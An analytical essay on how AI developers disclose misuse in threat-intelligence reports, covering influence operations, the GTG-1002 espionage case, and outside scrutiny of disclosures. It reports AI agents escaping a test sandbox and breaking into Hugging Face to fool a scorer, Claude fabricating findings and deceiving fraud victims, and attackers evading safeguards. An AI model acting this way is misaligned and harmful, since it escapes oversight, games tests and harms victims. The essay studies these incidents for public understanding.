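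Claude turned the actor's talking points into scripts and posts. It also drafted contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president, and scored staff articles to help decide whom to fire. The actor wanted it to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, so the actor switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic removed the account, built automated detection for similar behaviour and credited a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner.

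The table compares this case with one from each of the other companies. The OpenAI case comes from *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The Google case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, and the Microsoft case from *AI as tradecraft*, published in March 2026.

| Part of the case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
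|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | GTG-04001, a Russian speaker in Bangui | "Dark Clark", a group of accounts from Russia | "An attacker, or threat actor" | Jasper Sleet, a North Korean group |
| Activity | Propaganda on local radio | A fake think tank in Latin America | A planned wide-scale attack through an unknown software flaw | Getting remote jobs under false identities |
| What AI did | Scripts, contracts and staff scoring | Mostly internal reports to a superior | Helped develop the attack code, Google believes | Produced lists of names and tailored CVs |
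| Outcome | Daily broadcasts, rated Category 4 for reach | Public comment by politicians, rated Category 5 | Google "may have prevented" the attack | AI acted as a "force multiplier" |
| Caveat or omission | No audience figure | Number of accounts and ultimate operators not given | AI's role is a belief, not a finding | People still choose objectives and targets |

Microsoft's names for threat groups indicate their country, with "Sleet" for North Korea, "Blizzard" for Russia and "Typhoon" for China, but only readers who know the system will recognise the attribution. OpenAI didn't name a Russian agency. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, the company noted only that the operators asked about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation.

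Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. The think tank's local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, did much of the writing. The Category 5 rating therefore describes the whole operation and gives little indication of how much ChatGPT contributed.

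### Refusals and bans

Readers may take "the model refused" to mean that the company prevented the harm. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform serving virologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the network behind them, but it disclosed that the operator regained access within days. Without that disclosure, readers could have assumed that the ban had ended the operator's access.

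Refusals can also push users towards weaker models. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, the subject of the disputed 2011 papers. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the whole exchange took place on two older ones. Because Anthropic named both, outsiders can better judge how much help the researcher got, but attackers can also see which models had looser filters.

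In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with Claude and the biological filter hardly interfered. Anthropic wrote that this was "by design", since the filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Attackers can learn from this where the filter stops, but honest readers also learn that "biological safeguards" cover much less than the phrase suggests, which they probably wouldn't have found out otherwise. The disclosure seems justified, especially as anyone with an account could find the boundary by asking.

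### Catalogues of attacker techniques

Companies can use a public catalogue of attack methods to describe an intrusion without explaining how to carry it out. The best known is ATT&CK, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. ATT&CK sorts attackers' actions into tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are general ways of achieving those goals, such as phishing. Another MITRE catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

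An attacker learns almost nothing from a report that lists "phishing", because the entry for phishing is already public. Defenders gain more, since the entry suggests ways to detect and reduce the threat. The fixed vocabulary also limits accidental disclosure, as it does for software flaws scored with CVSS.

Anthropic used ATT&CK in its study of the 832 banned accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tooling such as writing malware. That figure shows security teams where misuse is concentrated without giving attackers any detail they could use.

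The ATT&CK catalogue was designed for human attackers, and an entry looks the same whether a model corrected the grammar of one phishing email or ran the whole campaign. Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now stand out by how they organise AI to carry out an operation, and that the shared frameworks would have to change. A warning that uses ATT&CK therefore needs a separate statement of how much the AI did on its own.

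When Anthropic reported that Russian freelancers had used Claude to write software for attack drones, it rated the systems by Technology Readiness Levels, a NASA scale that runs from a basic idea (1) to a system proven in use (9). The rating shows how close the freelancers came to a working weapon without revealing how they built it.

### Judgements of uplift, and counts

The companies also state how much they think the model helped. Anthropic considers whether AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth. In the bird-flu case, it judged that the uplift was limited and that the help was mainly clerical work in data analysis and study design. It based this partly on knowing that the two older models could not do expert-level biology.

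A judgement of "limited uplift" is harder to check than a trial result, because nobody watched the same researcher work without Claude. The same is true of Anthropic's more alarming judgement that several attackers ran campaigns that would previously have needed teams of skilled operators. This is plausible given how many victims they handled at once, but it is an estimate by people who know the field. Both judgements rest on the same kind of evidence, so they deserve about equal trust.

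The meaning of a count depends on what the company counted. Anthropic reported that one French-speaking hacktivist had 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them, so readers can distinguish targets from confirmed break-ins. Counts of output are less useful. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted little observable engagement. A headline citing "nearly 9,000 fake articles" would be accurate but could exaggerate the campaign's apparent reach.

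Attackers also exaggerate their own impact. A company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had dashboards showing millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Dark Clark operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. An AI developer that reads such conversations sees what the operators told their superiors, some of which is false.

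### The Breakout Scale

To assess influence operations without relying on the operators' claims, OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale. The scale has six categories, based on how far an operation's content has spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
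|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no pickup by other communities | Posts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked |
| 2 | Several platforms without pickup, or one platform with it | The French agency's fake news sites |
| 3 | Several platforms, with pickup by real communities on them | Anthropic's rating for propaganda by three Iranian institutions |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream outlets | The Central African radio station |
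| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None reported by OpenAI |

The scale is useful for public warnings because outsiders can apply it by searching for the content, without seeing any prompts. It shows readers whether an operation mattered and contains nothing an imitator could use.

Dark Clark is an example of how the grading works. The group spread fake audio recordings, including one in which an official of Bolivia's state water company supposedly revealed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. 24 Chasa reports that the Bolivian government issued a denial and that major media outlets published fact checks of other stories. The spread into news media would already justify Category 4, but OpenAI chose Category 5 because politicians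 in several countries had commented publicly.

A stricter grader might stop at Category 4, because Nimmo had in mind prominent people who amplify a message, especially by endorsing it, and at least one of these responses was a rebuttal. But a rebuttal also carries a rumour to people who had not heard it. Category 6 seems too high on this evidence, since denying a story is not a change of policy.

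Anthropic's grades are less consistent. It put a fake-news network in Bangladesh in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. Under Nimmo's definitions, the network belongs in Category 2, the grade Anthropic gave the Malaysian operation on similar evidence. The inconsistency is hard to notice in the report because Anthropic explains only the lowest category and says that the others measure increasing exposure.

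Grades can also change as evidence comes in. OpenAI (2025) reviewed the Stop News operation, which it had put in Category 3 a year earlier largely because of apparent partnerships with other organisations. One of the operation's main accounts on X had 172 followers, and there was no sign that anyone had re-shared its YouTube videos or that the media had cited them. A review like this takes little work, and other developers could do the same.

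Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI gave one Iranian operation two ratings, Category 4 for placing nearly 100 articles under invented bylines and Category 2 for its social media comments. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* describes the Iranian and Russian ratings as 4 and 5 out of 6 "for severity", but the scale measures spread. A widely shared but silly rumour could therefore rate higher than a forgery that reached a few hundred people and led to the arrest of one of them.

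A high grade may also please the operators. The Dark Clark group wrote reports to a superior and was eager to take credit, and OpenAI has now publicly confirmed that the group's campaign spread further than any other the company had disrupted. Withholding the grade would have denied the group that confirmation, but Latin American readers would also have missed the most useful fact in the case.

### Changes since February 2024

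AI developers' threat-intelligence reports took their present form in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft published companion accounts of five state-linked groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) briefly listed how each group used AI, sorting the uses into nine broad types such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what public non-AI tools could already do.

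Later reports contain much more about method, at least for computer intrusions. Anthropic's September report has diagrams of how attackers organised their AI agents, descriptions of their working routines and an appendix on the reusable instructions, or skills, that they wrote. It leaves out the prompts and working attack code, but an account of how a successful group divided up its work is still what Bostrom called a template hazard. Anthropic points out that public attack frameworks already give much of the same structure to anyone who downloads them. This makes the added risk smaller but doesn't remove it, because a newcomer still learns that the approach worked.

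The reports also list indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intrusion such as network addresses and file fingerprints. These are the safest details to publish because they help defenders find the attacker and give other attackers nothing to copy. But they may be becoming less useful. One Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its tools whenever security products detected them, so a published fingerprint could be out of date within hours.

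Anthropic was more cautious about biology. It said it withheld the names of institutions and countries, the specific biological agents and the research techniques. Yet its case studies name two viruses and a group of related ones, along with traits the researchers wanted to study or change. Anthropic presumably meant the strains and genes, which it did leave out. All the viruses are well known, so naming them reveals little, but the case studies are more specific than Anthropic's statement suggests.

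Severity claims have risen over the same period, though not steadily:

- OpenAI put none of the influence operations in its first report on the subject, in May 2024, above Category 2. By October 2026 it had reached Category 5.
- In January 2025, Google's threat-intelligence group wrote that attackers were getting productivity gains from its Gemini model but not yet new capabilities. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers used AI for more than productivity. The next edition, in February 2026, again spoke of "productivity gains", and the one in May described "industrial-scale" use.
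- Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) took a middle position in April, writing that attackers' objectives had not changed but their tempo had.
- Anthropic reported a largely autonomous espionage campaign in November 2025, and outsiders disputed how autonomous it was. In September 2026 it wrote that the same way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated.

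Some of this rise is surely real, because the models improved greatly over those years, but the wording is a poor measure of it. Google's wording grew stronger, then weaker, then stronger again within six months, more likely because of the cases at hand and who wrote the summary than because attackers temporarily retreated. Anthropic also cautions against equating autonomy with harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in its September report, a person directed every step.

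### What a company sees and what it chooses to publish

A developer can directly see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic says that it cannot observe an influence operation once the operation is live, and that it then relies on public sources and other companies' data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely use only one platform and sometimes use several models. In the dating-app fraud that Anthropic uncovered, Claude ran the fake personas while other companies' models suggested replies and made the pictures, so a report from any one of those companies alone would have described a much smaller fraud.

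Google and Microsoft have a wider view. Google draws on its Mandiant business, which investigates break-ins for customers, and its newest tracker covers Gemini and other non-Google tools. Microsoft sells security software that runs on customers' machines. Both companies can sometimes follow an attack to the victim, but they may know less about what an attacker typed into another company's chatbot.

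The choice of cases matters at least as much. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The contents list of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes scams, one case of "virtual targeting" and four covert influence operations, but no network intrusions, while Anthropic's report opens with a long section on intrusions. The reports can't establish that propagandists prefer ChatGPT and hackers prefer Claude, because neither company says how many cases it left out.

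Developers occasionally report a total that puts their selected cases in proportion. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which gives context for its five biology cases. The study of 832 accounts also goes beyond selected cases, but it includes only people whom Anthropic caught and banned. If skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, they are underrepresented.

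Companies also have commercial reasons to stress danger. A dangerous model sounds like a capable one, and some reported misuse hurts the company itself. In a report that also covered spies and extortionists, Anthropic accused competing Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. OpenAI rated a campaign of false claims about OpenAI data leaks Category 1, the lowest grade, but still wrote that it "should raise concerns". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also found no meaningful spread for a related campaign against data centres, which OpenAI depends on building, but called them a foundation of American technological leadership.

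Developers also have the opposite incentive, to show that everything is under control. Nearly every case ends with a ban, and Anthropic stresses that, apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse involved its strongest models. Statements that embarrass the company deserve more weight. For example, Anthropic admitted that Claude stayed in character for the dating fraud even when some of the people it was deceiving disclosed serious illness, which would be a hard admission to explain as marketing.

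Outside confirmation is better still. Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft published its own description of a technique the Russian espionage group used. All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the radio station before Anthropic removed the account. For most cases, though, the public has only the company's own report.

No one appears to have compared the four companies' reports systematically. Even counting the cases would be difficult, because the companies do not share a definition of a case. The radio station case involved one account, the Iranian propaganda case combined three accounts at three institutions, and OpenAI did not say how many accounts made up Dark Clark.

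## The November 2025 report on AI-run espionage and its critics

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a single case of misuse. A group that the company calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese and state-sponsored had used the coding agent Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Many security professionals complained that they could neither use the report nor check it.

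Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September and investigated it for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and, "as appropriate", the affected organisations. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, and believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

The company confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. It also wrote that the group had got into "major technology corporations and government agencies", which, if both plurals are exact, means at least two of each and at least four in total.

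According to the report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The group had to check everything Claude claimed. Anthropic's blog post of the same title, which probably had many more readers, mentioned the fabrications but used only the word "occasionally", not "frequently".

The report is 13 pages long, and Anthropic left out:

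- the victims' names and countries, and the exact number of break-ins
- any indicators of compromise, and the names of the tools the group used
- the version of Claude, and how many people and accounts took part
- its grounds for blaming the Chinese state
- its method of calculating the 80 to 90%

### The correction

Anthropic did correct one number in its blog post, which originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. A day later, the company changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the change at the bottom of the page. The original figure was roughly a thousand times too high.

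By then, *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, an SC Media column by Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, had repeated the mistaken higher rate and asked how the group had paid for so many requests. The corrected rate mostly resolves that question.

The full report says that the tempo "proves" the use of an autonomous model. Several requests a second show that a program was sending them, since nobody types that fast, but not how much the operators had decided when they wrote the program.

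The note at the foot of the post lists no change to the 80 to 90% figure. In September 2026 Anthropic called the case "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than the "high confidence" of the original post. But it did not present this as a correction, and one phrase in a summary is little evidence that the company had changed its mind.

### Missing indicators

The most common complaint was that the report lacked indicators defenders could use to search their own systems for the intruder. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who thought their absence "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out". The site asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

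According to The Stack, an offensive security specialist who goes by djnn said such reports normally include domain names, file fingerprints, techniques labelled with ATT&CK entries, and the tools the attackers used. djnn found none of these in Anthropic's report and asked how anyone was supposed to work out who was at risk.

Beaumont also said that existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools the group relied on. If he was right, most defenders lost little by not having the indicators, and the main loss was that outsiders could not test Anthropic's account.

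Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared indicators privately. That answers the complaint for the organisations that received them, presumably including those most in need. It does not help organisations that the same group attacked without using Claude, because Anthropic would not have known to contact them. If one recipient had publicly confirmed that the indicators matched a real intrusion, that would have removed much of the doubt without revealing the indicators.

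Anthropic can publish indicators when it chooses to, as it did in its September 2026 report. The 2025 report, which omitted them, was not typical of its time. A month earlier, the security company Volexity published indicators for another group that it believed was linked to China and using language models.

### Attribution without evidence

The blog post states how confident Anthropic is that the Chinese state sponsored the group, while the full report states the sponsorship as fact. Neither explains how Anthropic reached this conclusion. Bell, writing less than a day after publication, pointed out that no government agency had yet publicly supported the attribution, but added that this did not make it wrong. Beijing denied any involvement, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025), but one would expect a denial whether or not the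 attribution was correct.

Volexity was more open about how it concluded that the group it studied used language models. It cited the speed and variety of the campaigns and some nonsensical decisions, and conceded that no single fact was conclusive. Anthropic was similarly open in 2026, when it reported that two members of another Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Publishing such evidence lets readers weigh it, but also shows the group which mistakes exposed it.

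### What 80 to 90% could mean

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted Anthropic's automation figure. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got refusals and hallucinations.

His doubt is hard to settle because Anthropic never says what the figure is a percentage of. The company applies it to "tactical operations", "all tactical work" and "the campaign", and attributes the remaining 10 to 20% of "total effort" to the human operators. These could be very different quantities.

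The report contains enough detail to try out some possibilities. Two worked examples list Claude's steps beside those of the human operators and give the time each side took. The table below uses those examples and the blog post's estimate of four to six critical human decisions per campaign. The figure of 3,000 requests is an assumption based on the word "thousands".

| Unit of counting | Claude | People | Claude's share |
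|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, against critical decisions | 3,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Steps listed in the two examples | 23 | 4 | 85% |
| Time in the two examples | 3 to 10 hours | 7 to 30 minutes | 86 to 99% |
| Decisions to pick a target, escalate or take data | None | All | 0% |

Only the count of steps falls squarely within Anthropic's range. Anthropic may have calculated its figure this way, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, the measure is fragile because it depends on how finely the writer divides the work. Splitting each of the four human steps in two would lower Claude's share to 74%.

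Measuring Claude's share by time leaves out whatever people did before the examples begin, such as building the software that directed Claude. If Claude worked for 200 hours and people spent 10 hours reviewing the results, Claude's share would be 95%. If the same people had first spent 90 hours writing the software, and those hours were counted, its share would be 67%.

It is also unclear who checked Claude's false findings. Bell saw a tension between the high share of automated work and the fabrications, and the worked examples add to it. In them, a person reviews several hours of Claude's output in 2 to 20 minutes, which is little time for the "careful validation" that Anthropic says was necessary.

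Even the count of human decisions is ambiguous. If each of the 30 targets was a separate campaign, four to six decisions per campaign would total 120 to 180. If the whole operation was one campaign, people made only four to six decisions for all 30 targets, which is hard to reconcile with their approving each escalation.

If the 80–90% figure measures effort, the range is also wider than it looks, because one person does the work of five at 80% and the work of ten at 90%. Anthropic could have avoided this confusion by writing, "In the intrusions we examined most closely, Claude worked for hours between human reviews that took minutes. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations."

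### Few successes and ordinary tools

Bell calculated a success rate of 10 to 17%, taking "a handful" to mean three to five of the 30 targets. Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether a more traditional operation would have done better. Anthropic did not provide the baseline needed to answer that.

A low success rate may matter less than it seems, though. If the automation share does measure effort, and people would otherwise have had to do Claude's part, the group could attack five to ten organisations with the human work that one used to require. At Bell's success rates, that would yield between 0.5 and 1.7 break-ins on average. A team working by hand would have to succeed in half of its attempts to match the lower figure.

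Critics also said that the methods were ordinary. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," Beaumont told Ars Technica. Other researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been around for decades without making attackers much more capable. Anthropic also wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but concluded from this that other groups could soon do the same.

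The two sides therefore disagree about whether cheaper ordinary attacks are a serious problem. Daniel Card, a security researcher who called the report "marketing guff", complained that most organisations still have weak passwords and unpatched servers, and that attackers already break in with simple scripts. His complaint is unintentionally a good argument that cheaper attacks are a serious problem, because such organisations have reason to worry about more ordinary attacks.

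Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, although the model used in the espionage was closed. Anthropic may well have had commercial motives, but LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released open models.

Others gave the company more credit. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but asked for more detail. Bell thought that AI-driven attacks had arrived whether or not this case happened exactly as Anthropic described it.

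### Which missing facts would have helped attackers

Secrecy could justify some of the omissions but by no means all of them.

| Missing fact | What an attacker would gain | What an honest reader would gain |
|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic calculated 80 to 90% | Nothing | The meaning of the headline figure |
| Exact number of break-ins | Nothing | A success rate |
| Number of people and accounts | Almost nothing | Whether a small team could do this |
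| How often Claude made things up | A rough idea of how much checking to do | How far the autonomy went |
| Addresses and file fingerprints | Nothing to copy, but the group learns what to abandon | A way to search their own systems |
| Names of the open-source tools | A shortlist of tools that are already public | A way to test their defences |
| Grounds for the attribution | The group learns from its mistakes | A reason to believe it or not |
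| Version of Claude | Which model to try, until Anthropic closes the gap | Whether the problem affects the model they use |
| Victims' names | Which organisations had weak defences | Independent confirmation |
| Prompts and the group's software | A working method | Very little |
| How Anthropic detected the group | A way to avoid detection | Some idea of what Anthropic misses |

Anthropic was right to withhold the prompts, the software and its detection methods. Whether to name the version of Claude and the victims depends on timing and the victims' consent. But publishing the method of calculation, the number of break-ins and the size of the group would have done almost no harm, and these details bear directly on the claims that critics found hardest to believe.

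The report describes, phase by phase, how the group organised its work and got around Claude's safeguards. This is closer to a description of attack methods than most of what Anthropic left out, and it is the part an imitator could use. Anthropic warned that these techniques would spread.

### Comparison with the Hugging Face reports

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluation organisation METR published a 91-page analysis written with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The page counts come from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

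The table compares the kinds of facts Anthropic gave with those in OpenAI's report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Kind of fact | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | METR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | About 30, by sector only | Hugging Face and one customer's system at another named company; a further company stays anonymous | Hugging Face |
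| Models | "Claude" | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model | The same two |
| Timing | Month of detection and length of the investigation | Events from April to July, to the minute | Activity over six days, by the hour |
| Extent | "A handful" of break-ins | 41 servers and four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Evidence | Not described in detail | The company's own investigation, with outside advisers | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
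| The company's own mistakes | Safeguards that the group evaded for a time | Alerts in June and July that did not prompt a full response | Outside its remit |
| Stated limits | Sees only the use of Claude | Admits that it could have responded earlier | Missed a small part of the activity; relied heavily on often-unreliable AI agents for analysis |

The counts in the 2026 reports are easier to interpret than Anthropic's percentage, mainly because their units are clear. For example, when METR writes that about 60% of the traffic on the agents' message board at one stage concerned the attack, readers can tell that this is a share of messages and files.

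Outside access also changed the explanation of the break-in. Forlini reports that media accounts had commonly described it as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. With only OpenAI's report, readers would have had to rely on the company to explain its own agents' motives.

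OpenAI could say more than Anthropic partly because the attackers were its own agents, so it had their records and no opponent to tip off. Hugging Face had also already announced the break-in and published its own account in July, including lines of code. Anthropic's victims may have wanted to stay anonymous. These differences don't explain why Anthropic did not define its percentage.

The 2026 disclosures had gaps as well. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, as Forlini points out, so readers cannot tell whether the instructions encouraged the behaviour. But OpenAI described the intrusion step by step, giving more detail about the method than Anthropic did. It says it had told the maker of the software it ran internally about the flaws and helped check the repairs.

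METR's independence was limited too. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, could remove any non-public information, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free. It admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It says on the first page of its report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

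According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that independent investigations of agents that misbehave on their own should establish, among other things, which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. These questions apply equally well to GTG-1002. Anthropic published none of Claude's reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether it ever identified the work as possible espionage.

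## Checking whether readers can judge severity

Anthropic learned how readers would take its GTG-1002 report only after publishing it. A writer can catch many problems with a warning before publication by showing a draft to about 20 people from the intended audience who know nothing about the finding.

### A test with two warnings

The readers see two warnings about the same hazard class, one of them about a graver finding. They pick the graver one, state who is at risk, and say what would change their mind. Here is an invented pair:

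- "We asked 20 office workers with no security training to break into a small-business network. Nine succeeded with the model's help, and none with the internet alone."
- "Professional security testers broke into the same network in nine hours with the model's help, and in ten without it."

Most readers should pick the office workers as the more severe case, because the model lets them carry out attacks they could not have managed before. If the writer had instead described the two findings as "meaningful assistance with intrusion" and "significant assistance with intrusion", readers would have to guess, and some would choose wrongly because "significant" sounds stronger.

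If all 20 readers guessed, 15 or more would choose correctly only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. Half the readers should see the pair in reverse order. The pair should also be fairly close in severity, since anyone can rank a nuisance below a catastrophe.

| Question | Answer that signals a problem | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Which is worse? | Readers split about evenly | The label lacks a scale of harm or a comparison |
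| Which is worse? | Most pick the milder one | An alarming word outweighs the facts beside it |
| Who is at risk? | "Everyone", or many different answers | The writer left out the actor or the likely victims |
| What would change your mind? | "Knowing what 'High' means" | The grade needs a definition |
| What would change your mind? | "Hearing it from someone else" | Readers doubt the source, which rewording won't cure |
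| What would change your mind? | "Nothing" | Readers are reacting to the hazard class and ignoring the details |

A good answer to the last question would be "if people did just as well without the model", because it shows that the reader understands the baseline.

The writer's colleagues should take the test too, because new wording will not help if a company's own safety team cannot agree on which finding is worse. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, covers both people who use avalanche warnings and the professionals who write them.

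The test covers only honest readers. A draft could pass by revealing too much, so the writer has to sort the facts first and show the readers only what is ready for publication.

### How people read "likely" and "rare"

Nobody seems to have published a test like this on AI warnings. The nearest evidence comes from climate reports and medicine leaflets, whose writers also use graded words for risks that readers cannot check for themselves.

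The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the United Nations, officially defines terms such as "very likely" (a probability above 90%) and "very unlikely" (below 10%). Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words. Another could open the official table of probabilities at any time. A third saw the official range of numbers beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

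A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Adding numbers lowered the medians to 24% and 17% respectively, and cut the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

The official table helped much less. About 6% of volunteers' ranges completely fitted the official meanings without the table, and 13.5% did with it. A developer that defines its terms in an appendix should therefore expect the definitions to help little.

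In the groups without numbers in the text, 64% of volunteers also put at least some of the terms in the wrong order, and half still did so when the text included numbers. This matters for Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Specialists can probably tell these apart, but the general public may not be able to.

The study may exaggerate the problem for unlikely events. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" had a second negative, as in "very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue", which is hard to read. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

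The main result has held up elsewhere. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers everywhere took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% read the terms as intended, and 40% did when they saw the numbers, so numbers helped but most readers still misread the terms.

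Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suggests changing the definitions to suit the readers. He and others asked Americans what the IPCC's terms meant in daily life and set new boundaries accordingly. About 40% of British and Australian readers' answers matched the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. AI developers, in contrast, chose the words "High" and "Critical" first and then attached technical definitions to them.

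Readers of medicine leaflets show the same distortion at low probabilities, where most AI catastrophes would fall. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 120 patients taking cholesterol-lowering statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. In another study, of 187 people, readers made more accurate estimates from absolute frequencies (counts of people affected) than from words for two of four side effects, and they were more satisfied with the frequencies.

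These experiments varied how explicit a warning was about the chance of harm. There is less evidence here on how explicit it should be about the consequences. In the 2009 climate study, volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability when it described a vague outcome, the "most extreme" hot nights, than when it described a sea-level rise of 4 metres. The events differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not explain the result. Still, a phrase like "other heinous crimes" might make a reader overestimate the chance of harm as well as its size.

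Adding numbers can make a finding harder to understand. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports randomised trials in Norway and the United States that tested how well readers understood evidence on whether wearing glasses protects against Covid-19. The evidence was mixed, and a plain sentence about this raised the odds that readers understood it by a factor of 1.82. Adding a margin of error roughly halved the odds, because more readers concluded that the evidence was very uncertain. A technical report needs the margin of error, but a public warning may do better with a sentence such as "The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit."

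### The colour-coded terror alerts

The United States used a very abstract public warning for nine years. From March 2002, the federal government announced the risk of terrorism on a five-colour scale, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over when it opened in 2003. *Homeland Security Advisory System*, from the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security, defines orange as "High Risk", meaning "There is a high risk of terrorist attacks." The scale was supposed to reflect both the probability of an attack and its gravity, so when the colour changed, a reader could not tell which of the two had changed.

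The scale's bottom two levels also went unused in all 17 changes of level between 2002 and 2006, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. With no lower level in use for comparison, "elevated" became the normal state.

According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit for the US Congress, even federal agencies and states generally received no specific threat information or advice when the colour-coded threat level rose from yellow to orange. DHS then narrowed its warnings. In August 2004, for instance, it raised the level only for the financial sector in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington, and suggested protective measures.

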